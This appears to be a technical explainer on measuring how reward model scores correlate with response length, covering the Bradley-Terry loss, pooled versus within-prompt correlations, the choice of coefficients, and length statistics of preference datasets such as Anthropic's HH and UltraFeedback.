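# How strongly reward model scores correlate with response length

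## Reward models, preference data and response length

A reward model is a language model with an output layer that gives a prompt and a response a single numerical score. Developers train it on people's choices between responses, treat its scores as estimates of response quality, and use them to train or steer other language models. In many openly available reward models, longer responses score higher, but the reported correlations between score and length vary widely. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured a correlation of 0.72 for a reward model trained on answers to general questions and about −0.3 for one trained to recognise harmless responses, in *A Long Way to Go*.

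### Tokens, preference pairs and reward models

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word is usually split into several. Response length is the number of tokens in the response, excluding the prompt, although some researchers count characters or words instead.

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for fitting language models to human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT models, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned a pretrained model on example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then trained a reward model on comparisons between responses. Finally, they trained the SFT model further so that the reward model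 scored its responses higher. RLHF is now one part of a longer process. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it beside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and he lists length bias among RLHF's unexpected difficulties.

Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labeled as chosen and the other as rejected. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Other datasets don't use paid labelers. Some take their labels from forum upvotes, and others instruct a language model to write one good response and one deliberately unhelpful one. Human labels are noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so no reward model could have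 predicted all their choices.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) builds its reward model from an SFT model with an added linear layer that outputs a single number for the whole response. Most later reward models follow this design. The design has no term that adds points for each token, so any dependence on length is learned in training.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

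The usual training loss rests on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. For a prompt x, a chosen response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, with r for the score, the probability that a labeler prefers y₁ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

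and the loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

If the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one 2, the gap is 1, the implied probability is about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the scores are reversed, the gap is −1, the probability falls to 0.27, and the loss rises to 1.31. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss over all pairs, which means widening the gap where the model ranks a pair correctly and closing or reversing it elsewhere.

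The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so scores of 103 and 102 would give the same loss as 3 and 2. A single score therefore has no meaning by itself. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring response to the other.

### What developers do with the scores

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm samples responses from the language model, scores them, and changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. A penalty holds the model close to the SFT model it started from. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the distribution that such training would reach at its optimum. With the SFT model as the starting point and β for the strength of the penalty, it is

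$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The score appears in an exponent, so modest score differences have large effects. If a longer response scores half a point more than a shorter one and β is 0.25, its odds relative to the shorter one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

Much of the gain in reward model score during reinforcement learning can come from longer responses. Singhal and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to general questions, and its average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in score remained; the rest came from the shift towards longer responses. The share that remained was 27% on their dialogue dataset and 53% on their dataset of technical questions. They also replaced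 the reward model with a formula that scored only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting responses to those of the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model 56% of the time, against 58% with the real reward model. The judges were language models and may favour length, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison is better evidence of how little the reward model added to the length formula than of response quality.

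Best-of-N selection leaves the language model unchanged. The developer samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the reward model's ranking of responses to the same prompt matters. If length raises the score, longer candidates win more often than their content warrants, but the chosen response cannot be longer than the longest candidate. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight responses from the SFT model on WebGPT, the average length rose to 141 tokens, the most that best-of-8 selection from that model could have reached with any reward model. Reinforcement learning reached 230 tokens because it changed what the model wrote.

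Developers also use scores to filter training data. They may keep only high-scoring responses for further fine-tuning, or label the better and worse of several responses as a new preference pair. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, created such pairs from five responses to each of about 60,000 instructions. If scores rise with length, the chosen responses will be longer, and a model later trained on the data can acquire the same tendency even if the original reward model isn't used in its training. When a filter applies one cut-off to all prompts, prompts that call for long answers will also take up more of the retained data if they get higher scores.

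### How a reward model can learn length from its data

Consider a dataset in which the longer response is the chosen one in 60% of pairs, and a very simple reward model that can detect only which response is longer. It gives the longer response an advantage of s points. Its average loss is

$$L(s) = -0.6 \log \sigma(s) - 0.4 \log \sigma(-s)$$

The loss is smallest when s equals log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It is then 0.673, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives every response the same score. This improvement is small, but training will still produce it. It would vanish if the longer response were preferred in 50% of pairs. A real reward model takes the whole text as input, so the weight it puts on length depends on how much length still improves its predictions once it has used everything else it can detect. Where other signals are hard to learn, the model can rely heavily on an easy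 one such as length.

This calculation does not depend on why the longer responses won. Labelers may simply like long answers, or they may like something that tends to come with length. A longer summary can cover more of the original, so Stiennon and colleagues treat length as a confounding factor in summarisation. People preferred the summaries of their RLHF models to human-written ones, but controlling for length reduced that preference by about five percentage points. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference modelling on forum data, suggests that length correlates with upvotes on StackExchange because longer replies indicate more effort from the writer, and possibly better content.

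Length can also correlate negatively with preference, for reasons that have little to do with taste. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that in preference data built from the outputs of weak language models, the rejected responses are generally longer than the chosen ones. The suggested cause is that small models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn that short responses are better, when the real fault was repetition. In all these cases length predicts the label, and the loss cannot distinguish the cause of a preference from a feature that correlates with it.

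### Imbalance, correlation and bias

The longer-preferred rate is the share of a dataset's preference pairs in which the longer response was chosen. Computing it doesn't require a reward model. A dataset is imbalanced with respect to length if this rate differs from 50%. The rate was between 55.7% and 63.1% in the three datasets Singhal and colleagues studied.

Estimates of how often the longer response is preferred depend on how they are calculated. In an audit of about 155,000 human preference pairs, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that the shorter response won in 40.3% of pairs. The remaining 59.7% is not the rate at which the longer response won, because it also includes pairs of equal length. Average lengths don't give that rate either. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that the chosen and rejected responses in the preference data for Tülu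 3, an open language model, average 443.9 and 441.3 tokens. The averages could be this close even if the chosen response were slightly longer in many pairs, because a few very long rejected responses could offset the difference.

The correlation between score and length depends on both the reward model and the responses used to measure it. Lamparth and colleagues make the same point about a related measure, the weight of length in a linear approximation of the score, which changes with the responses used to estimate it. Imbalance in the training data is one possible source of a correlation, but when Singhal and colleagues removed the imbalance from their dialogue dataset and trained a new reward model, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

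Length bias is the difference in score that length causes when the quality of the content is held fixed. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes it as high scores for long responses regardless of their actual helpfulness, which leaves out penalties on length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, include these penalties. They consider a reward model unbiased if length alone makes no difference to the score when the correctness of an answer stays the same. They explicitly do not require scores to be neutral towards length overall, which seems right. If longer answers to some class of questions really are better, an accurate reward model will give them higher scores, and the correlation will be positive without any bias.

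How much of the correlation between score and length is bias depends on what one assumes about quality. Huang and colleagues write the score as the sum of an underlying reward and a term that depends on length. To estimate the length term from ordinary scored responses, they assume that the expected gap in underlying reward between two responses is zero whatever their lengths. They therefore treat any systematic trend of score with length as bias and subtract it. The correction raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, so the assumption works at least acceptably there. If length and quality are correlated in the data, the assumption fails and the correction removes some of the quality signal. Singhal and colleagues note that length may be a legitimate feature to optimise, since longer responses can be more informative.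 Lamparth and colleagues point out that preference data alone cannot fully settle the matter, because a feature that causes the true reward and one that only correlates with it can explain the same choices equally well.

Stronger evidence comes from deliberately changing a response's length or from comparing the reward model with people on the same texts. In an early example, Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with minimal edits. Their larger reward model scored the edited summary higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, the figures were 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. This larger gap is hard to explain by the quality of the shorter summaries, because people judged the same kind of edit.

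A reward model's scores can correlate positively with length even if the model penalises verbosity. Fein and colleagues report a correlation of 0.27 between score and length on a broad benchmark for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model. Yet they count it among the newer models that penalise verbosity, based on a test that used concise and wordy versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems.

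## How to measure the correlation

The correlation of 0.27 that Fein and colleagues report for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is a Spearman coefficient over all the responses in a benchmark, with length measured in characters. Other researchers use Pearson coefficients, count tokens, or compare only responses to the same prompt, and these choices can change the size and even the sign of the correlation. To measure it, researchers collect responses to a set of prompts, score them with the reward model, count their lengths, and correlate the scores with the lengths. The main difficulties are choosing the responses and combining different prompts.

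### Which responses to score

Preference datasets are the most convenient source, because their responses are already written and labeled. Huang and colleagues used all 5,970 responses in RewardBench's 2,985 pairs. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used held-out pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and annotated. The drawback is that the better response in a pair may also tend to be longer. In the OpenAssistant test pairs, the chosen response was longer 66% of the time. A reward model that ranked every pair correctly would therefore score the longer response higher in 66% of pairs, even if length did not affect its scores.

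Within a single pair, the correlation between score and length can only be +1 or −1. A perfect reward model would get +1 in the 66% of pairs where the chosen response is longer and −1 in the rest (assuming no pair has equal lengths), for a baseline average of 0.32. Chen and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model trained on OpenAssistant ranked 86.8% of pairs correctly when the chosen response was longer, but only 39.3% when the rejected response was longer. These figures imply that it scored the longer response higher in about 78% of all pairs (0.66 × 0.868 + 0.34 × 0.607), for an average correlation of 0.56, well above the baseline. Any report of a correlation measured on dataset pairs should include the percentage of pairs in which the longer response was chosen, since that percentage determines the baseline.

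Sampling all the responses from a single SFT model avoids part of this problem. These responses also resemble the candidates that the reward model will score in best-of-N selection or early in reinforcement learning. Singhal and colleagues drew eight responses per prompt. Fein and colleagues scored 64 responses to each of 512 instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. They also used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, to generate 64 responses to each of 807 school mathematics questions, and scored those.

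The result depends on the sampling settings. Singhal and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 and a repetition penalty of 1.2. A lower temperature makes the responses more alike in both length and content. The repetition penalty makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. Without it, more responses would be long only because of repetition, and the correlation would probably be lower. A correlation measured on the SFT model's responses may not hold for the much longer responses the model writes after reinforcement learning, so it is worth measuring again.

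The third option is to score the outputs of many models. Huang and colleagues did this with 184 models and 805 AlpacaEval prompts. The responses vary more than those of a single model. Pairs also differ more in length than in RewardBench, where about 60% differ by less than 600 characters, compared with fewer than 40% in the AlpacaEval comparison. But better models may also write longer or shorter answers, so the correlation combines how length affects the reward model's scores with real differences in quality between the models.

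The number of responses per prompt mainly affects noise. If score and length are unrelated and roughly normally distributed, the correlation among eight responses to one prompt has a standard deviation of 0.38. With 64 responses, this falls to 0.13. Averaging over 500 prompts with eight responses each gives a standard error of about 0.017. Given a fixed budget, adding prompts is usually better than adding responses per prompt, because the effect of length can vary from one prompt to another, as Fein and colleagues point out.

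### Counting length

Singhal et al. and Chen et al. measure length in tokens. Several other published correlations use characters, including those in Huang et al., the benchmark correlations in Fein et al., and the correlation in *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* also measures length in characters. Words are less common, although Fein et al. use them to describe the length of their mathematics answers.

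Multiplying every length by the same constant does not change a correlation, so counts in tokens and in characters would give identical results if every token had exactly four characters. The responses in *PIKA* come close to that ratio, averaging roughly 5,000 characters or 1,300 tokens. The ratio differs for program code, formulas and many languages other than English, so the choice of unit matters most in mixed datasets. A Chinese response usually has far fewer characters than an English one with the same content. In a dataset with both languages, a character count partly reflects the language of the prompt, which can affect a correlation over all prompts. This has little effect on comparisons between responses to one prompt, because they are usually in the same language.

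Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Reward models built from different language models often have different tokenizers, which give different counts for the same response. When comparing reward models, it is best to count every response with the same tokenizer, or to count characters, so that only the scores differ.

A published correlation with length may not involve reward model scores. For example, *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of how to reduce bias by reweighting training data, gives a correlation of −0.228 between the weight its method assigns to each training pair and the difference in words between the chosen and rejected responses.

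### Truncation and chat templates

Most evaluators cap the length of generated responses. Singhal and colleagues set the limit at 256 tokens. On Stack, their dataset of technical questions, responses from the SFT model already averaged 203 tokens. After reinforcement learning the average was 257 (the extra token is presumably a marker), so nearly every response must have reached the limit. If all responses have the same length, the correlation is undefined. If only some reach the limit, their measured lengths are too short, and many will stop mid-sentence. A reward model may give them low scores for being unfinished, which would weaken a positive correlation or even produce a negative one.

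The simplest way to avoid cutting responses off is to raise the length limit. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should report the share of responses that reached the limit and compute the correlation with and without them. Excluding them removes the longest responses and narrows the range of lengths, which can change the correlation.

The reward model can also limit the length of its input. If its software cuts off everything after the first 2,048 tokens, two responses of 3,000 and 4,000 tokens that are identical up to that point will get the same score, although their recorded lengths differ. Truncation also changes where the model computes its score. According to Fein and colleagues, the score usually comes from the network's internal state at the last token of the input, which in a truncated response is somewhere in the middle of the original text.

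A chat template is the format in which a model receives a conversation, with markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The reward model should receive the template it was trained with, because the wrong one can change its scores. The length count should cover only the response. Including a fixed number of markers with every response doesn't distort the correlation, but including the prompt can. In a conversation with several turns, Chen and colleagues give the reward model all the earlier turns as input, so a count of the full input would mostly measure the length of the conversation. If the responses include written-out reasoning before the answer, the evaluator should either include that reasoning in both the scoring and the length count or leave it out of both.

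### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients

All three common coefficients range from −1 to +1. The Pearson coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line. For n responses with lengths ℓᵢ and scores rᵢ, and with bars for averages, it is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (\ell_i-\bar{\ell})(r_i-\bar{r})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\ell_i-\bar{\ell})^2 \, \sum_i (r_i-\bar{r})^2}}$$

The Spearman coefficient is the Pearson coefficient of the ranks: the shortest response has length rank 1, the next 2, and so on, and likewise for scores. With dᵢ for the difference between the two ranks of response i, and no ties, it simplifies to

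$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The Kendall coefficient compares every response with every other one. It counts the pairs in which the longer response has the higher score, subtracts those in which it has the lower score, and divides by the number of pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \operatorname{sgn}(\ell_i-\ell_j)\,\operatorname{sgn}(r_i-r_j)$$

A Kendall coefficient of 0.4 therefore means that the longer response scores higher in 70% of pairs, provided there are no ties.

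These coefficients can differ greatly when there are outliers. Suppose five responses have lengths of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 2,000 tokens and scores of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 5. Among the first four, longer responses always score lower, but the fifth is by far the longest and scores highest. The Pearson coefficient is +0.60, the Spearman coefficient is 0 and the Kendall coefficient is −0.20. The coefficients also differ when the relation is curved. If every doubling of length added the same number of points, both rank coefficients would be exactly 1, while the Pearson coefficient would be lower.

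Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients can differ on the same data, even when the data are normally distributed. In that case, a Pearson coefficient of 0.60 corresponds to a Spearman coefficient of 0.58 and a Kendall coefficient of 0.41. A reader who compares a Kendall coefficient from one paper with a Pearson coefficient from another could see a difference between the reward models where there is none.

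Ties are common because lengths are whole numbers and many responses may stop at the same limit. The short Spearman formula is wrong when there are ties. The usual solution is to give tied responses the average of their ranks and apply the Pearson formula to those ranks. The tau-b version of the Kendall coefficient adjusts the denominator for ties.

The choice of coefficient should depend on how the scores will be used. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so a rank coefficient suits it. Chen and colleagues report rank coefficients alongside Pearson because reward models learn to rank. In reinforcement learning, the size of the score differences matters too, which makes the Pearson coefficient more relevant. None of these coefficients shows how many points a longer response gains. Reward models also use very different scales. On RewardBench 2, the average score of a chosen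 response was 0.51 for an older reward model based on DeBERTa and 18.06 for one of the Skywork models. Huang and colleagues subtracted 0.001 points per character from the scores of every reward model. The penalty improved how most of the models ranked systems, but it did nothing for one model and made another worse, which they attribute to the differences in scale. An evaluator who wants to know the effect in points should report a slope, along with the standard deviation of the scores.

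### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

The pooled correlation treats all responses to all prompts as one set of points and computes a single coefficient. To get the within-prompt correlation, the evaluator computes a coefficient for each prompt separately and averages these over the prompts. With P prompts and ρₚ for the coefficient among the responses to prompt p, it is

$$\rho_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\rho_p$$

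Papers sometimes use similar names for different correlations. Singhal and colleagues use "within batch" for a correlation averaged over sets of eight responses to the same input, which is a within-prompt correlation. Chen and colleagues compute a Pearson correlation "within the global minibatch", meaning across all the examples in one training step. Those examples come from many prompts, so this is a pooled correlation.

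| Source | Responses scored | Responses per prompt | Coefficient | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Samples for held-out prompts | 8 | Pearson | Within-prompt |
| Chen and colleagues | OpenAssistant test pairs | 2 or more | Pearson, Spearman, Kendall | Pooled |
| Huang and colleagues | RewardBench pairs | 2 | Spearman | Pooled |
| Fein and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | Several | Spearman | Pooled |
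| Fein and colleagues | Samples for AlpacaEval and mathematics prompts | 64 | Pearson | Within-prompt |

To average within-prompt correlations, the evaluator has to drop any prompt whose responses all have the same length or the same score, since such a prompt has no coefficient, and should report how many prompts were dropped. The simple average gives equal weight to a prompt whose responses differ by 5 tokens and one whose responses differ by 500. The evaluator can instead subtract each prompt's average length and score from those of its responses and compute one coefficient over all the responses, which gives more weight to prompts with a wide spread.

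Taking absolute values before averaging over prompts can suggest a correlation where none exists. If a prompt has eight responses whose lengths and scores are unrelated, its coefficient still has an average absolute value of about 0.31. Fein and colleagues average the signed coefficients over prompts first, and take absolute values only to summarise their five reward models. That summary doesn't show whether the models prefer long or short responses. Neither does the average absolute value of 0.293 that Huang and colleagues give for 33 reward models on RewardBench, because a preference for short responses raises it as much as an equally strong preference for long ones.

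The two types of correlation can differ because a pooled figure also includes differences between prompts. The sum in the numerator of the Pearson coefficient splits exactly into two parts. With nₚ for the number of responses to prompt p,

$$\sum_{p,i}(\ell_{pi}-\bar{\ell})(r_{pi}-\bar{r}) = \sum_{p,i}(\ell_{pi}-\bar{\ell}_p)(r_{pi}-\bar{r}_p) + \sum_{p} n_p(\bar{\ell}_p-\bar{\ell})(\bar{r}_p-\bar{r})$$

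The first part on the right compares responses with others to the same prompt. The second compares each prompt's average response length and score with the overall averages. The second part can be much larger than the first if some prompts call for a sentence and others for an essay.

### Why the pooled figure can shift

The Bradley-Terry loss does not determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. Suppose that a constant c(x), which may be different for every prompt x, is added to all scores for that prompt. The gap between the chosen response y₁ and the rejected response y₂ becomes

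$$\big[r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt doesn't change the loss for any pair, because the constant cancels. Two reward models that differ only in these per-prompt constants therefore fit the preference data equally well. They also have the same within-prompt correlations, because the constants don't change the differences between scores for the same prompt. However, their pooled correlations can be very different.

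A small example has two prompts with three responses each. Prompt A has responses of 20, 30 and 40 tokens with scores of 3, 2 and 1. Prompt B has responses of 200, 210 and 220 tokens with scores of 6, 5 and 4. For both prompts each additional 10 tokens lowers the score by one point, so both correlations are −1. The average length over all six responses is 120 and the average score is 3.5, and the pooled Pearson coefficient is

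$$\rho = \frac{770}{\sqrt{49{,}000 \times 17.5}} \approx +0.83$$

Differences within the two prompts contribute −40 to the numerator of 770, and the difference between the prompts contributes +810. Prompt B has longer responses and higher scores, which outweighs the negative relation within each prompt.

Subtracting 3 from the scores for prompt B makes them 3, 2 and 1, the same as for prompt A. The difference in average score disappears, so only the −40 remains in the numerator:

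$$\rho = \frac{-40}{\sqrt{49{,}000 \times 4}} \approx -0.09$$

The following table adds a larger shift. The loss is the average over the three possible pairs for each prompt, with the shorter response in each pair as the chosen one.

| Change to B's scores | B's scores | Average loss | Within-prompt correlation | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 5, 4 | 0.25 | −1 | +0.83 |
| −3 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.09 |
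| −6 | 0, −1, −2 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.92 |

A rank coefficient doesn't solve the problem. With the shift of −3, the pooled Spearman coefficient falls from 0.54 to −0.48.

In a real reward model the offsets are not entirely arbitrary, because the same network scores every prompt. If it has learned from preference pairs to add points for length, it will probably also give higher scores on prompts with longer responses. That part of the pooled correlation does reflect what the model has learned about length. But other features of a prompt, such as its topic or language, can also shift all of its scores, and the preference loss does not penalize this. Training a reward model to predict absolute ratings does constrain the offsets, because the loss increases if the predictions for a prompt are all one point too high.

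*Poolwise* (2026), a study of reward models for selection across prompts, directly checks for such differences. It splits the prompts of HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, into a longer and a shorter half and compares the average scores that 17 released reward models give to each half. It also repeats the comparison with a generic prompt, which helps separate the prompt's influence from that of the responses.

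Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that the distinction matters in practice. They trained a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and penalised any correlation between the quality output and length. The penalty applies separately to the chosen and the rejected responses in a minibatch, so it mainly compares responses to different prompts. On the test pairs, the pooled correlation almost disappeared. But the model ranked 82.4% of pairs correctly when the chosen response was longer and only 45.4% when the rejected response was longer. By the same calculation as before, it still scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% in the labels. Its average correlation within pairs was thus about 0.46, down from 0.56. The penalty therefore reduced the preference for longer responses to the same prompt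 by far less than it reduced the pooled correlation.

### Intervals

A correlation measured on a limited number of prompts needs a confidence interval, and the bootstrap is a convenient way to compute one. From a set of P prompts, the evaluator draws P prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each drawn prompt, and computes the correlation. The evaluator repeats this a few thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

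Drawing single responses instead would usually make the interval for a pooled correlation too narrow. Responses to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths and share the same offset, so 64 responses to each of 512 prompts contain much less information about differences between prompts than 32,768 independent responses would. In the two-prompt example, if the evaluator draws whole prompts, half of the draws contain both A and B and give a pooled correlation of +0.83, while the other half contain the same prompt twice and give −1. The interval covers almost the whole possible range, which is appropriate for two prompts. Drawing six single responses makes the result look far more certain than it is, because on average 31 out of 32 draws include responses to both prompts, and all of those give a positive correlation.

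To compare two reward models, the evaluator should score the same responses with both, use the same resampled prompts for both in each repetition, and compute a confidence interval for the difference between their correlations. When many systems have answered the same prompts, responses from the same system also resemble each other, so conclusions about new systems require resampling systems as well as prompts.

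Papers often report confidence intervals without stating the unit of resampling. Fein and colleagues give 95% intervals for their correlations on RewardBench 2, such as 0.597 to 0.624 around an estimate of 0.611, but the captions do not name the unit. Another interval, 0.256 to 0.298, does not contain its estimate of 0.305, so at least one of those numbers must be a misprint.

### Which figure answers which question

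The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-N selection. The candidates all answer the same prompt, so a prompt-level offset shifts their scores equally and cannot change which one scores highest. Fein and colleagues make this argument, and in their AlpacaEval tests the pooled correlations were on average about three times as large as the within-prompt ones.

It is useful to report how often the longest candidate wins alongside the pooled correlation, because this share is more informative about selection. *PIKA* reports both for 5,000 prompts with five responses each. The pooled correlation was 0.31, and the reward model preferred the longest response for 30.8% of prompts. *PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor. That is a fair reading, but the longest response still won about one and a half times as often as the 20% expected if length were unrelated to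 score.

The within-prompt figure is also the right one for reinforcement learning that compares responses to the same prompt. ReMax, one of the algorithms Chen and colleagues use, takes the score of a sampled response and subtracts the score of the response the model produces when it always picks the most probable next token. Both scores include the prompt's offset, so it cancels. More generally, an offset doesn't change the optimum of RLHF, because it multiplies the probability of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. An offset can matter when scores are clipped. Chen and colleagues tried limiting scores to between −4 and 4, among other ranges. If a prompt's offset puts all its responses above 4, they all receive the same reward, however good or bad they are.

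The pooled correlation is relevant when scores are compared across prompts, for example to rank systems that answered different sets of prompts or to filter a whole dataset with one cut-off. The offsets affect the outcome in these cases, so the measurement should include them, even though the preference data did not determine them.

If all systems answer the same prompts, each offset adds the same amount to every system's total and leaves the ranking unchanged. Huang and colleagues remove the offsets before averaging by subtracting the score of a baseline model's response to the same prompt. They then convert each difference into a probability of preference and average these probabilities for each system. Length can still influence such a ranking, and the most direct test is to correlate each system's average response length with its final result.

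### What to report

Two figures are comparable only if a reader can tell whether they measure the same thing. A report should therefore state:

- the reward model and its version, the chat template, and any limit on the length of its input;
- the source and number of the prompts, and the number of responses to each;
- who or what wrote the responses, with the sampling settings and the maximum length if a model generated them;
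- the unit of length, the tokenizer if the unit is tokens, and whether the count includes anything besides the response;
- the share of responses that reached the length limit, and whether the calculation includes them;
- the coefficient, how it handles ties, and whether it is pooled or within-prompt;
- for a within-prompt figure, how the average weights the prompts and how many prompts had no defined correlation;
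- the interval and the unit of resampling;
- the spread of lengths, both within and between prompts;
- for preference pairs, the longer-preferred rate.

If the scores come from a Bradley-Terry model, reporting both the pooled and within-prompt correlations is worthwhile, since both use the same scores and lengths. A file listing the prompt, length and score of every response would let readers compute either one themselves.

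## Preference datasets and the reward models trained on them

Singhal and colleagues built their WebGPT reward model (correlation 0.72) and their harmlessness reward model (about −0.3) from the same language model, LLaMA-7B, and measured both in the same way, so the difference must come from the preference data and the prompts. Public preference datasets differ in who wrote the responses, how they were labeled and how often the longer response won. Most of the figures below come from six of these datasets.

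### Anthropic's HH dataset

HH, short for "helpful and harmless", is a dataset of paired replies from the AI company Anthropic. Each pair contains two language model replies to the same conversation, and a person chose the better one. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) counts 118,000 helpful and 42,000 harmless pairs in the training set. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), the helpful replies come from three kinds of model: a model with 52 billion parameters, the same model with a reward model selecting among its samples, and models trained with RLHF. So an earlier reward model had already influenced some of the replies people compared.

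HH replies are short. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports averages of 82.2 tokens for chosen replies and 73.6 for rejected ones. Its version of HH has 115,396 pairs, close to the size of the helpful part alone, so these averages probably describe only helpful pairs, although the paper doesn't state this.

The best available figure for how often people preferred the longer reply is 58%, from *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025). It covers about 5,000 test pairs from rm-static, a version of HH, with helpful and harmless pairs combined. The researchers trained ordinary reward models on 30,000 other pairs from the same source. The model built on Qwen2.5-7B ranked 80.7% of test pairs correctly when the chosen reply was longer and 56.9% when the rejected reply was longer. For the model built on Gemma2-9B, the figures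 were 80.9% and 47.6%, the second of which is slightly below chance.

These accuracies show that Qwen2.5-7B scored the longer reply higher in about 65% of pairs and Gemma2-9B in about 69%, while the people who labeled the data preferred the longer reply in 58%. The average correlation between score and length within pairs is 0.30 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.38 for Gemma2-9B, compared with 0.16 for a model that ranked every pair correctly.

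Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model on HH and used it to score 4,000 responses from an SFT model. They plot the scores against the logarithm of length and call the correlation strong, but they give no coefficient for the plot. An appendix gives coefficients for HH's evaluation sets, labelled with the names of three language models. The Pearson coefficient is 0.39 for BLOOMZ, 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.18 for Alpaca, and the Spearman coefficients are within 0.02 of these. "Strong" seems generous for such values, because a straight-line relation with length accounts for only 15% of the variance in scores when the Pearson coefficient is 0.39, and 3% when it is 0.18.

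It is also unclear whether the three names refer to the models underlying the reward models or the models that wrote the responses, and Shen and colleagues don't state whether they pooled responses to different prompts. Regardless, the coefficient more than doubles between rows with the same preference data, so the dataset alone does not determine the correlation.

The same paper shows that a correlation measured before reinforcement learning can be a poor guide to how response length changes afterwards. With the ordinary reward model, average response length on HH rose from 502 to 513 for BLOOMZ, from 468 to 503 for LLaMA and from 513 to 689 for Alpaca (in a unit the paper does not name). Alpaca had the largest increase but the lowest correlation. Three cases don't establish a pattern, and the models differ in other ways, but a low correlation didn't prevent longer responses.

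For the harmless part of HH, the correlation between reward and length is negative instead of positive. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on this data, and it ranked 68% of held-out pairs correctly. Its within-prompt correlation was about −0.3, and reinforcement learning with this reward model alone did not lengthen the responses. They attribute this to short responses, such as refusals, often being harmless. The responses eventually looked strange, which they take as a sign that harmlessness scores correlate with other shallow features. The result appears in one appendix paragraph, without a confidence interval or the share of training pairs in which the longer response was preferred, so the sign is more informative than the exact value.

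PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, contains pairs of chatbot responses with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, which its creators merged into one preference. In the version that Dong and colleagues used, the chosen responses are again shorter, averaging 70.4 tokens compared with 74.6 for the rejected ones. The gap is small, perhaps because the merged label also reflects helpfulness.

### UltraFeedback and SHP

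UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, not humans. Its creators took about 64,000 instructions from existing collections and had four language models, drawn from a larger set, answer each one. GPT-4 rated the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Four answers make six possible pairs. Dong and colleagues kept every pair with unequal ratings, leaving 340,025 pairs from 63,591 prompts, or 89% of the possible number. The chosen answers average 279.5 tokens and the rejected ones 211.1.

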